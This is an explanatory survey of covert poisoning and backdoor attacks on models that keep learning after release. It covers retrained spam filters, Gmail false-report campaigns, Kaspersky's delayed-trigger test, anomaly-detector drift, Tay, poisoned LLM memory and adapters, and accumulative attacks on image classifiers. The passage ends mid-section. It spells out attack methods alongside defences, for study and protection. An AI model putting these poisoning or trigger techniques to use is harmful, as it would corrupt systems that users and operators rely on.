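# Covert attacks on deployed AI models through online learning and on-device fine-tuning

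## How a model changes after release, and where an attacker can act

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training the program on examples. The developer normally tests one fixed set of weights, the release, and then publishes it or puts it into service. Many models change afterwards. A spam filter keeps learning from the mail it receives, a phone keyboard adapts to its owner, a company fine-tunes (trains further) a model it has downloaded, and some experimental chat models adjust their weights during a conversation. The deployed model, the one now in use, is the release plus every update since.

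Anyone who can influence those updates may be able to change the model's behaviour without entering the developer's systems. This is usually called poisoning, which means supplying training data or feedback chosen to change a model's behaviour for the attacker's ends. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists three cases from outside the laboratory: the chatbot Tay, which Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and took down after less than 24 hours of contact with users; Google's Gmail spam filter, which attackers targeted with millions of emails; and the malware-classification service VirusTotal. In each case the attackers crafted their samples after the initial release and relied on further updates. NIST nevertheless regards poisoning as difficult in practice, because the attacker needs some control over the training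 process. The difficulty depends a good deal on the form of training, since some forms give every user some control.

### Weights, training steps and checkpoints

A weight sets how strongly one quantity in the model affects another. A small classifier may have a few thousand weights, while a language model on a phone may have a few billion. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps. In each step, the program runs the model on an example, uses a loss function to measure how wrong the output was, and computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise if each weight rose a little. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that would lower the loss.

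Online learning carries out these steps on data that arrive while the model is in use. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, study the most basic version, online gradient descent:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ, xₜ, yₜ)

The new weights equal the old weights minus the step size times the gradient. Here θₜ denotes the weights at step t, η the step size, xₜ the example that has just arrived, yₜ its label (the answer the learner takes to be correct) and ℓ the loss.

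A very simple spam filter might have only two weights. One multiplies the number of times the word "prize" occurs in a message, and the other multiplies the number of times "meeting" occurs. At release, the weights are 2 and −1, so a message containing each word once scores 2 − 1 = 1. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), converts this score to a spam probability of 0.73, and the message goes to the spam folder. If the recipient marks it as legitimate, the filter learns from the report. With the logistic loss that Wang and colleagues use, the gradient for a message labelled legitimate is the predicted spam probability times the word counts, here (0.73, 0.73). At a step size of 0.5, each weight drops by 0.37, to 1.63 and −1.37. The same message now scores 0.27, which gives a spam probability of 0.57. A second identical report lowers the weights to 1.35 and −1.65 and the probability to 0.43,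 and from then on the message reaches the inbox. Real filters have far more weights and usually take smaller steps, but the arithmetic is the same.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training*, a guide for app developers, recommends checkpoints for comparing versions and for resuming a run that failed midway. Checkpoints also allow rollback, which is returning a deployed model to an earlier saved version.

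If Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the successive updates, the deployed weights are

θ(deployed) = θ(release) + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_T

The spam filter's current weights are its release weights plus two updates: (1.35, −1.65) = (2, −1) + (−0.37, −0.37) + (−0.28, −0.28). Many other histories would have produced the same two weights, so someone who has only the deployed model cannot tell what changed it. An engineer also cannot repair the model simply by subtracting a bad update later, because each gradient depends on the weights at the time. Without the first report, the second would have moved each weight by 0.37 instead of 0.28. Undoing an attack cleanly therefore requires a checkpoint from before the attack and a lineage, which is the record of the data and updates that turned the release into the deployed model.

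If each user's device adds its own term to the sum, users can end up running different models. A language model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. The usual method for fine-tuning with limited computing power, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves each such matrix W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The model then computes with W + BA. For a W of 1,000 by 1,000 entries, a B and an A with an inner dimension of 8 hold 16,000 numbers in total, compared with a million in W. These small added weights are called an adapter. If phone number i trains its own adapter, it runs W + BᵢAᵢ, so a million phones with different histories run a million different models. All of them hold the same W, and a digital signature on W would be valid on every phone. But two phones can answer the same question differently, so a test of one phone's model is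 weak evidence about another's.

### Forms of change after release

| Form of change | What the model learns from | Where the computation happens | Whose model changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central retraining | Data and feedback that an operator collects from users | The operator's servers | Everyone's, at the next version |
| Federated learning | Data that stay on many users' devices | Each device computes an update and a server combines them | Everyone's |
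| On-device fine-tuning | One user's local data | That user's phone or computer | That user's alone |
| Test-time learning | The inputs the model is handling at the moment | Wherever the model runs | Depends on how long the system keeps the update |

The Gmail and VirusTotal cases both involved central retraining. This practice is common but not universal. Apple says in an overview of its foundation models that it does not train them on private personal data or user interactions.

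Federated learning trains one shared model without collecting the raw data. As *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) describes it, each device updates the model locally and sends the resulting parameters to a coordinating server, which merges them into a global model and sends that back to every device. The server cannot easily trace the parameters to any particular message or photo. This helps protect privacy, though researchers have reconstructed private data from gradients. It also makes poisoning harder to detect.

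Phones can fine-tune small language models, at least on expensive hardware, though this was in some doubt until recently. *LoRA-generating hypernetworks for efficient on-device LLM generative personalization* (Augenstein, Ding and colleagues, 2026) calls gradient training computationally prohibitive on a mobile device. A month later, *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann, 2026) reported complete training runs on an iPhone 17 Pro. Training an adapter for a 3-billion-parameter model on one user's 405 past product reviews took 1.74 hours and 47% of a battery charge. With a history of 987 reviews, a full battery ran out before training finished. On a separate movie-tagging task, adapters trained on the phone improved personalisation as much as adapters trained on a server. *MobileFineTuner* (2025) describes a software framework for fine-tuning on ordinary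 phones.

Phone assistants do not yet train a separate version of their model for each user. According to Geyko and colleagues, the language models on today's phones ship with identical weights to every user, and any personalisation comes from text placed in the prompt. For a time, Apple let app developers train adapters of about 160 MB each for its on-device model, but developers trained them on a Mac or Linux machine, and users with the same system version downloaded the same file. According to a June 2026 reply in the developer-forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit*, support for adapters ends as of version 27 of Apple's operating systems.

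Augenstein and colleagues propose personalizing weights with a second network, a hypernetwork, which they train once and off the device. On the phone, it processes samples of the user's writing and outputs an adapter without any gradient steps. The sum still describes this method on the phone, but the update rule above does not. Any text in those samples shapes the weights, just as training data would. An attacker who could slip messages into the samples could therefore influence the weights, although the paper tests quality and resource use and does not examine attacks.

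The owner might not notice such an update. On the iPhone that Geyko and colleagues used, training had to run in a foreground app with the screen on, so the owner would probably notice a run of several hours. Their movie-tagging histories were short, with a median of 36 records, and training on them took about three minutes. Android allows more work in the background.

Test-time learning, also called test-time training, trains the model on the same input it is about to answer. Update formulas vary, but the important difference for security is how long the update lasts. A system that discards the update after each input limits the damage to that input, while one that keeps it lets an early input affect later answers.

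### Stored memory leaves the weights alone

A system's behaviour can also change in lasting ways while the model's weights stay the same. Many assistants save notes about their users and insert them into later prompts. Others use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant ones to the prompt along with the question. Adding a document to the collection can change the system's answers until the document is removed.

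The same material can change a model's behavior through the prompt or through an adapter. If a system copies ten of a user's emails into the prompt as examples, they affect the replies for as long as the system keeps including them. The hypernetwork of Augenstein and colleagues can instead turn the emails into an adapter, which keeps working even if the emails are deleted. The difference matters to a defender because an operator can list and read stored notes and delete a bad one, but nobody can inspect an adapter to find the sentence that caused a problem.

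An attacker can still cause harm by tampering with a system's memory. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical medical assistant in which an attacker plants a false record in long-term memory. The record has no effect until a clinician asks for a dosage. The system then retrieves it, and the model reasons correctly from a false premise to a dangerous answer. What is stored in memory can also affect the model's weights if an operator later trains on saved notes or conversations.

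### Four positions for an attacker

An attacker may supply data, feedback, or the starting model, or may control the device or the channel that delivers updates. These positions have very different requirements.

To supply data, an attacker needs a way into the stream from which the model learns. The attacker can send email to reach a spam filter, upload files to reach a malware scanner, or publish a page to reach a system that ingests web pages. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies this kind of access as the most common assumption in research on fine-tuning attacks. The attacker doesn't need access to the weights, but often can't control the labels, since a human or another program may assign them.

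Wang and colleagues compare two attackers who both know the learning algorithm and the filter that guards it. The strong attacker also knows the entire stream of honest data and can insert examples anywhere in it. The weaker, more realistic attacker knows only the data that has arrived so far and can insert examples only at fixed moments. The researchers prove that if the filter only rejects examples above a certain size, the strong attacker can bring a logistic classifier within a distance ε of chosen target weights of size λ using a number of examples proportional to log(λ/ε). Getting ten times closer to the target therefore takes only a fixed number of additional examples. The weaker attacker does much worse than the strong one on easy problems, where the classes lie far apart, but the gap narrows on hard ones. These results concern small classifiers and do not carry over directly to language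 models.

To supply feedback, an attacker needs accounts whose votes the system counts. In the spam example, the sender of the message chose x and the person who clicked "not spam" chose y. An attacker who controls only y can still steer the model by rewarding some of its outputs and punishing others. Zhang and colleagues imagine a travel assistant that learns from ratings. An attacker's automated accounts give it five stars whenever it picks a particular scam provider and one star when it picks a legitimate company, until it prefers the scam provider. The attacker needs enough votes to outweigh honest users, which is presumably easier on a subject that few people rate and harder where the operator limits how much any one account can contribute.

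An attacker can train or alter a model and publish it as a starting point for others. The attack requires a victim who adopts the model, but the attacker needs no further access. NIST observes that developers commonly build on third-party models, and researchers have shown that malicious behaviour planted in such a model can survive both the user's own fine-tuning and additional safety training. The attacker can also upload a malicious adapter to a sharing site, and an adapter takes far fewer resources to make than a model. Even the personal adapters of Geyko and colleagues depend on a supplier, because the phone trains them on top of weights into which a server has already merged an adapter for the general task.

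An attacker usually needs a break-in or an insider to control the device or the update channel. In another scenario from Zhang and colleagues, an attacker uses stolen credentials to replace the model stored under the label "latest", and each system that restarts fetches the poisoned copy. On a user's device, the attacker must get past the software or hardware that isolates the model from other programs. Tsiatsikas and colleagues find that this isolation makes attacks harder but that numerous studies have bypassed it. However, their review of 71 papers covers only running models on a device, not training them there.

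Federated learning is an important exception. Every participant controls a device that sends updates, so an attacker can alter the update directly instead of finding data that would produce it. NIST calls this model poisoning, to distinguish it from data poisoning, and also uses the term for maliciously built starting models. Degrading the shared model for everyone usually takes a large percentage of the devices, according to NIST, but an attack on a few chosen inputs can work with fewer.

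### Poisoning, prompt injection and backdoors

Reports sometimes confuse poisoning with prompt injection, the better-known attack on language models. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of its operator's. The model's weights don't change, so the instructions stop having any effect once the text leaves the prompt, unless the system has stored something. If it saved a note, the instruction can return in a later session, and if the operator trains on the transcript, the injection becomes poisoning. Li and colleagues exclude prompt-only attacks from their survey because they define a fine-tuning attack by a change in the model's parameters. Successful poisoning continues after the attacker has left and can affect people who never saw the attacker's text. It therefore also matters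 how long the planted change survives later updates, which is called its persistence.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when a particular input or condition, the trigger, is present. According to NIST's glossary, the trigger must also be rare in normal operation, because otherwise the model would misbehave in front of ordinary users and arouse suspicion. Early triggers were small patches on an image or odd words in a sentence. Li and colleagues list later ones that include long text templates, topics and a switch of language, so it is better to think of a trigger as a pattern than as a specific word or patch. The kind of trigger affects who can set it off. If the trigger is an odd word, the attacker has to get that word into the input later, but if it is a topic, the attacker can wait for an innocent user to bring it up.

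Poisoning without a trigger can make a model perform worse in general, or make it gradually less likely to refuse harmful requests of all kinds. Li and colleagues call the second effect safety alignment drift.

### What makes an attack covert

An attack is covert only if its inputs look like ordinary use and ordinary tests do not reveal its effect. The attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay did not meet the second condition, because Tay's behaviour was so plainly wrong that the company withdrew it within a day.

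An attacker's inputs can pass for ordinary use because each is unremarkable on its own, like a single five-star rating. Their content can even be harmless. In experiments, Li and colleagues found that entirely benign fine-tuning samples can weaken the safety behaviour of models trained to follow instructions. A filter that searches for harmful text will not stop such samples.

The two-weight filter illustrates the other condition. Suppose a spammer sends the message with both words to his own accounts and twice reports it as legitimate, and that each message in the operator's routine test contains only one of the words. The attack lowers the spam probability of "prize" alone from 0.88 to 0.79 and that of "meeting" alone from 0.27 to 0.16. Neither verdict changes, so the filter still passes every test. But the spammer now has a crude backdoor, because adding "meeting" to a message with "prize"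 gets it into the inbox.

In larger models, test questions leave far more room for behaviour of this kind to go unnoticed. NIST cites work showing that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a naturally occurring feature of the data without further assumptions about the attack. However, attempts to plant behaviour sometimes fail. Earlier research reported that one backdoor carried over between languages almost perfectly in larger models, but when Li and colleagues tried it on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters, roughly the size that phones can run, it failed completely. Whether an attack is covert also depends on the tests in use. An operator who logged the spam filter's probabilities as well as its verdicts would have seen the figure for "prize" fall by nine points after two reports.

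## Spam filters and intrusion detectors retrained on what they receive

Spam changes all the time, so operators retrain their filters on recent mail, and some of that mail comes from spammers. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested how much damage an attacker could do through this retraining. Their target was SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed an organisation that retrains it periodically, for example weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker writes the text of the attack messages but does not control the headers, which record details such as a message's sender and route. Every attack message enters the training set labelled "spam".

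Correctly labeling the attacker's messages as spam does not protect the filter, because this attacker wants it to block legitimate mail. A user who keeps finding real messages in the spam folder may switch the filter off, which lets all the spam through. A business could also use the method to keep a rival's messages from a customer.

### How SpamBayes scores words

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every token w a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). The raw score compares how common the word is in the two kinds of mail:

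P(w) = a / (a + b)

Here a is the share of the spam messages in the training set that contain w, and b is the share of the legitimate messages that do. If the training set is half spam, P(w) is simply the share of messages containing the word that are spam. A word that has occurred only once or twice would get an extreme score on very little evidence, so the filter blends P(w) with a default value x:

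f(w) = (s · x + N(w) · P(w)) / (s + N(w))

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how much the default counts. To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes the tokens whose scores are furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and combines their scores into one using Fisher's method, a statistical test. With its default settings, it labels a message legitimate if the score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" if it is in between.

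Suppose the training set holds 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and the word "escrow" occurs in 20 legitimate messages and no spam. With s = 1 and x = 0.5, the word's score is 0.02. If the filter then trains on 101 attack messages containing "escrow" as spam, the score rises to 0.83. The same attack moves a common word such as "thanks", which occurs in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, only from 0.33 to 0.35. If a message's only informative words were ten as rare as "escrow", the message's score would rise from almost 0 to 0.99.

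*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011), a later overview by an overlapping group of researchers, traces the weakness to this difference between rare and common words. Any particular rare word is unlikely to appear in tomorrow's mail, but most messages contain several rare words. An attacker who shifts the scores of nearly all rare words will therefore affect most messages.

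### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Adding a word to an attack message does not weaken the message's effect on the other words, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every word. Nelson and colleagues approximated this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and with the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old system of online discussion groups. When 101 attack messages containing the Usenet words made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage because it lacks slang and common misspellings.

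Although the attack needs only 1% of messages, it is hardly covert. Its messages are huge. At 2% of the training set, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail together. An operator who looked at message length would find it easily, and users would notice that a third of their mail had gone missing.

Nelson and colleagues also tested a focused attack, which is much harder to notice. An attacker who wants to block one particular message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract, sends spam containing words the message is likely to include, such as the competitor's name, products and employees. The test used 20 randomly chosen target messages and a mailbox of 5,000 messages. With 300 attack messages (6% of the mailbox, although the paper gives it as 16%), guessing 30% of the words in the target changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets.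 With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. Most other mail has little to do with the bid and should arrive as before, and a customer who was not expecting the bid has no reason to look for it.

Neither of the two defences in the paper solves this problem. The more successful one, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests how each message affects the filter before adding it to the training set. It trains one small filter on 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the candidate, then compares how well they classify 50 messages with known labels. It does this with five different samples and averages the results. Every dictionary-attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between the two rejected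 every attack message and no ordinary spam. Huang and colleagues later reported that removing the messages RONI rejected had a modest side effect. The share of legitimate mail classified correctly fell from 98% to 95%, while the share of spam classified correctly rose from 80% to 87%.

RONI failed against the focused attack because the attack targets a message that has not arrived yet, which the 50 test messages may not resemble. Any test on a fixed sample has the same problem.

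The other defence recalculates the thresholds for "spam" and "unsure" from the scores in the current training mail. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so messages might keep their ranking even if their scores change. In the experiment, the filter no longer sent legitimate mail to the spam folder, but it labelled almost all spam "unsure" even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training mail, which leaves the user to sort the mail by hand.

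### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

The work described so far assumes that the attacker cannot choose the labels. Huang and colleagues considered this reasonable for SpamBayes because its users are individuals and small organisations with no motive to corrupt their own filter. They added in a footnote that webmail is different because many of its users may be malicious and mislabel messages on purpose.

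Some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported massive amounts of spam to Gmail as "not spam" to shift the boundary between what the filter accepts and what it blocks, according to *Attacks against machine learning*, a blog post by Elie Bursztein (2018), who worked on Google's defences against abuse. There were at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. They used the same method as the two-click attack on the two-weight filter described earlier, but against a filter that serves all Gmail users.

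Bursztein's account, which comes from the defending side, establishes that the attacks took place but not that they worked. He gives no figure for how much the attacks changed the filter, and does not report that any of the four attempts let more spam through. Gmail also combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a neural network and other methods he does not name, so changing one of them might not have been enough to let more spam through.

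Bursztein recommends three precautions. The operator should limit how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to the training data, for example by giving each additional report from the same user less weight. Before release, the operator should run the new classifier and the old one on the same traffic and compare the results. The new classifier should also have to pass a test on a "golden" set of hand-picked attacks and normal messages.

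### Kaspersky's attack on its own filter

The security company Kaspersky tried to get past precautions of this kind in a test on its own product, described in *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* on its research site, Securelist. The target was DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious email until the company can update its other filters. The network examines only technical headers, including their order, the message's identifier and the name of the mail program. Its training labels come automatically from the main anti-spam engine's verdicts on customers' mail.

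In the scenario, an attacker wants Kaspersky's customers to stop receiving mail from a particular company. The attacker sends them messages with headers that imitate the company's and obvious spam text, such as known phishing links. The engine blocks the messages because of their text, so every label is correct, as with SpamBayes. The network then learns that the headers are a sign of spam.

Once the forged messages exceeded about 5% of the training data, the network showed a strong tendency to quarantine the company's real mail. Precision (the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam) and recall (the share of all spam that the network found) hardly changed, partly because of how the company builds its test set. Training and test data come from the same stream of mail, so the experimenters put the same proportion of forged messages into both. The test then counted the poisoned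 network as correct when it marked a forged header as spam. The company's real mail, where the error would have shown up, is a tiny part of the total.

Securelist points out that with 100 million training messages, 5% means 5 million forged ones, which monitoring would probably detect. The experimenters then added a trigger, which cut the share needed to 0.1%, or 100,000 messages in the same example. Some mail programs write the date and time into the message identifier, so the experimenters gave the forged messages a timestamp matching the day the new version of the network would go into service. The victim's own mail program supplies this trigger, so the attacker only has to wait for that date.

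A real attacker is unlikely to know the release date, so a final experiment set the trigger date a year ahead. No test before release showed any sign of the attack. Running the new network beside the old one would not reveal it either, unless the trial included the trigger date.

Kaspersky found a better test than accuracy for the attacks without a delay. It compared the distributions of the old and new networks' scores on legitimate mail using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must shift to match another. To learn how large a difference is normal, the company first compared networks trained on clean data from different periods. The test showed significant differences for most of the poisoned networks but not for the one with the delayed trigger. For that case, Kaspersky recommends auditing the training data.

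The experimenters had an advantage over an outsider because they knew exactly which headers the network uses and where its labels come from, but the poisoning itself required only the ability to send email.

### Gradual drift in anomaly detectors

An intrusion detector often has no labelled attacks to learn from, so it learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything too different. Kloft and Laskov (2010) study a very simple version in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. The detector represents each event, such as a request to a web server, as a point x, and takes the average of past points as the centre c of normal behaviour. It accepts a new point if its distance from c is at most a radius r, and raises an alarm otherwise. It then uses the accepted points to update c.

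This lets an attacker move the centre in small steps. Suppose that r = 1, that the detector has learned from 1,000 points, and that the attacker's real goal is to send something 3 units from the centre. The detector would reject it today. So the attacker sends a harmless point exactly 1 unit from the centre, in the direction of the target, and the detector accepts it. If each new point has a weight of 1/1,000, the centre moves by 0.001. The next point can lie 0.001 further out, and so on. After i points the centre has moved by

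D = i/1,000

The target becomes acceptable once the centre has moved 2 units, because the target is then exactly 1 unit away. That takes 2,000 points. Moving the centre all the way to the target takes 3,000.

A detector that averages over everything it has ever seen is harder to move, because each new point counts for less than the one before. The first has a weight of 1/1,001, the thousandth 1/2,000. Adding up these steps gives approximately

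D = ln(1 + i/1,000), or i = 1,000 · (e^D − 1)

| Attacker's aim | Points needed, fixed weight of 1/1,000 | Points needed, average over all past points |
|---|---|---|
| Detector accepts the target (D = 2) | 2,000 | about 6,400 |
| Centre reaches the target (D = 3) | 3,000 | about 19,000 |

The number of points an attacker needs grows in proportion to the distance with a fixed weight, and exponentially with unlimited memory. But unlimited memory also slows adaptation to legitimate changes. Suppose the traffic changes for an innocent reason, such as a new version of a website, and the detector accepts all the new traffic. With a fixed weight of 1/1,000, the centre covers half the distance to the new normal after about 700 points. A detector with unlimited memory that has already averaged over 100,000 points needs another 100,000 to get as far. An operator can compromise by making the fixed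 weight smaller, which slows the attack and the legitimate adaptation by the same factor.

The figures in the table assume that the attacker knows where the centre is, that the detector accepts every attack point and that no ordinary traffic arrives in the meantime. The last assumption matters most. Ordinary points pull the centre back, and they pull harder the further it has moved. If the attacker sends a share ν of all traffic, the push and the pull balance with the centre at

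D = r · ν/(1 − ν)

beyond which it will not move on average, however long the attacker continues. To move it by 2 units, the attacker would have to send two thirds of all traffic. By then the detector would also be raising alarms at nearly everything else, because points within 1 unit of the old centre lie at least 1 unit from the new one.

Real attacks can start much closer to normal traffic. Kloft and Laskov recorded ordinary web requests and compared them with 20 types of exploit from a standard penetration-testing toolkit. The exploits lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so the formula predicted that an attacker would need at least 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of an exploit with a predicted minimum of 15.2%, the attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. The researchers point out that sending even 5% of a popular site's traffic would take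 substantial resources. On a server with little traffic, the attacker would need fewer requests.

They also propose a safeguard in which the operator holds new data back, for example for 24 hours, and uses it to estimate the detector's false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds a limit, 0.5% in their experiments, the operator restores an earlier version and pauses updates. This works because an attacker who shifts the centre far enough also leaves some ordinary traffic outside the accepted region. While updates are paused, the detector cannot adapt to legitimate changes.

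*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) found the same kind of drift in a more complicated detector, using real traffic data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 main nodes. The detector used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few main patterns in which traffic on the network's links rises and falls together, and raised an alarm when traffic did not fit them. The attacker controls one node and plans to flood a particular route. During the week before the flood, the attacker adds irregular bursts of junk traffic on that route, so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal.

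On clean data, the detector missed 4% of floods. Junk that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased this to 24%. Adding the junk gradually over several weeks was more effective. When it raised traffic volume by only 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading the detector after three weeks. Huang and colleagues call this "Boiling Frog" poisoning. They explain that removing flagged traffic before each weekly retraining does not prevent it, because the traffic is flagged by last week's detector, which has already learned to tolerate almost as much junk as this week brings.

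The same group built a sturdier detector, Antidote, which looks for patterns using the median absolute deviation instead of the variance. A few extreme values can greatly change a variance but have little effect on a median. Huang and colleagues report that this substantially reduced the influence of the junk. Some other detectors may resist gradual poisoning better to begin with. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) reported in *Can't Boil This Frog* that neural networks monitoring industrial plants were comparatively hard to poison while they learned online.

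### Microsoft's Tay

The March 2016 attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay took place in public, unlike these attacks. NIST lists it as poisoning, but the evidence that Tay learned its insults from users is weak.

Microsoft confirmed that Tay had posted offensive messages after what it called a "coordinated attack" and took responsibility for a "critical oversight". Its first statement, quoted by Snopes (2016), made it seem that learning was to blame: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". But CNN reported that Tay would repeat anything a user said after "repeat after me", and that other users had tricked it into agreeing with hateful remarks. Repeating a sentence on command doesn't change the model's weights, so it is not poisoning in the sense used here.

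The researcher Russell Thomas reconstructed the events on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). By his account, users of the message board 4chan spent hours trying to provoke Tay, with little success, until someone discovered the repeat function at about 16:50 on the first day. Instructions appeared on the board five minutes later. Thomas at first wrote that Tay had absorbed the dictated text and reused it, but withdrew this claim the same day because he could find no evidence for it. Davi Ottenheimer, who says he examined tens of thousands of Tay's posts, concludes in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that the objectionable ones had almost always been dictated by users.

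Some of Tay's remarks were not dictated by users in the same conversation, such as a sentence about Hitler it produced when asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Thomas thinks this was an ordinary mistake by a program assembling sentences from a large body of text. But he had no access to Tay's code, and the public record does not rule out some learning. He also quotes an anonymous developer whose own chatbot picked up racist language within a day or two of going online, mostly from one user. The developer left it running to see whether it would recover, and some months later it still occasionally made racist remarks.

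## Image classifiers trained on a stream of new data

An image classifier is usually a neural network with millions of weights, so researchers have to run an attack to learn its effect, whereas an engineer can often work out on paper what a poisoned message will do to a spam filter. Most of the experiments use two collections of small pictures, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and cars. The researchers feed the pictures to a network in batches, as if they were arriving from users, and tamper with some of them as an attacker would. They want to know whether an attacker can prepare a change without anyone noticing, and whether the change lasts once the tampering stops.

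### A collapse in a single step

If an attacker lowers a classifier's accuracy a little with every batch, an operator who watches the accuracy will see it fall and stop the training. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, split the attack into two phases to avoid this. In the first, the attacker keeps accuracy roughly normal while making the network extremely sensitive to one particular batch. In the second, the network trains on that batch and its accuracy collapses in one step.

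The method exploits the basic update rule. Let g be the gradient of the loss on ordinary test images, h the gradient on the next training batch and η the step size. One training step changes the loss on the test images by approximately

−η (g · h)

The dot product g · h is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. They normally do, because a change that helps the network with one batch of photographs tends to help with others. With a step size of 0.1 and a dot product of 2, the loss falls by about 0.2. In the first phase, the attacker steers the network towards weights that still classify images well but make the dot product for the chosen batch strongly negative. If the dot product reaches −30, a step of the same size raises the loss by about 3, more than the loss from guessing among ten classes at random (2.3).

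In the main experiment, the network reached 83.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 40 passes through clean data. After 1,000 poisoned updates, its accuracy was still 82.1%. A single training step on a chosen clean batch then cut it to 27.7%. Without the earlier poisoned updates, even a maliciously altered batch reduced accuracy only to 72.1%.

These figures come from a simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker changes the model updates directly. The attack was much weaker when the attacker could only make barely visible changes to the training images. The final step lowered accuracy by between 3 and 12 percentage points, even though the attacker had altered every image in the preparatory batches. The experimenters also assumed that the operator would tolerate some loss of accuracy during the preparation, which they halted only if accuracy fell below about 80%.

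The main defence they tested was gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update. The table shows accuracy after the final step in the federated simulation.

| Limit on the size of an update | One poisoned batch, no preparation | One clean batch after 1,000 poisoned updates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% | 21.7% |
| 10 | 72.1% | 27.7% |
| 1 | 83.4% | 69.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 81.0% |

The tightest clipping limit nearly stopped this version of the attack, but a more aggressive preparatory phase still reduced accuracy to 76.6%. Clipping also slows learning from legitimate data. Pang and colleagues also tested four anomaly detectors, and all four rated images from the preparatory phase as closer to normal than images from conventional poisoning.

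The attacker needs to know the network's current weights and which batch will arrive last. Participants in federated learning receive the weights, but users of a model on a company's servers do not. An operator could also catch the collapse by applying each update to a copy of the network and testing the copy before deploying it. If the operator restores the checkpoint from just before the collapse, the network is still fragile and the same batch will break it again. A safe checkpoint has to come from before the preparation, during which nothing seemed to be wrong.

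### A threshold in attack strength

Accuracy can also collapse suddenly under a steady attack with no preparation. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, analyse an attacker who tampers with the labels in every batch. A "teacher" supplies the correct labels, the attacker shifts each one part of the way towards a false label, and a "student" learns from the shifted labels. The parameter C sets how strongly the attacker prefers small shifts, and the attack strength is 1/C.

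For a linear model and very large batches, the student's weights settle at

w = w_true + d (w_false − w_true), where d = 1/(1 + C)

If the attacker wants every answer reversed, w_false is −w_true, and the formula becomes w = (1 − 2d) w_true. At C = 1.1, the factor 1 − 2d is about 0.05. The student's scores shrink to about a twentieth of their proper size but keep their signs, so it still classifies everything correctly. At C = 0.9, the factor is about −0.05 and every answer is wrong. Accuracy drops from 100% to zero as the attack strength passes 1. Before that point, the only sign of the attack is the smaller scores, as with the two-weight spam filter.

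Small batches help the attacker because the shift can be tailored to each image. When examples arrive one at a time, the student's average weights reach the halfway point at C = 3, a third of the strength needed with very large batches. However, random fluctuations make the fall in accuracy more gradual. If the attacker can change only a tenth of the labels in a large batch, the critical strength is ten times higher.

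The researchers also tested the attack on real images, using the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST and the cats and dogs from CIFAR-10. All four types of network, from logistic regression to large pretrained networks in which only the last layer was learning, lost accuracy abruptly beyond some threshold. The tests included no defences, and the attacker could read the student's weights and intercept the whole stream.

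A student that receives only honest labels converges on the teacher's answers, so this kind of damage should fade after the attack stops, as it does in the anomaly detectors discussed earlier.

### Backdoors fade under honest updates

One might expect a backdoor to last longer, since honest data rarely contain the trigger and training on them should do little to weaken it. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* by poisoning a network once and then updating it with clean data. They trained it on half of the MNIST or CIFAR-10 training images and used the rest for 15 rounds of updates. To simulate changing data, they rotated the MNIST digits by another 4 degrees each round, or shifted the colours of the CIFAR-10 photographs slightly. Without the updates, accuracy fell from 99% to 46% on MNIST and from 92% to 74% on CIFAR-10.

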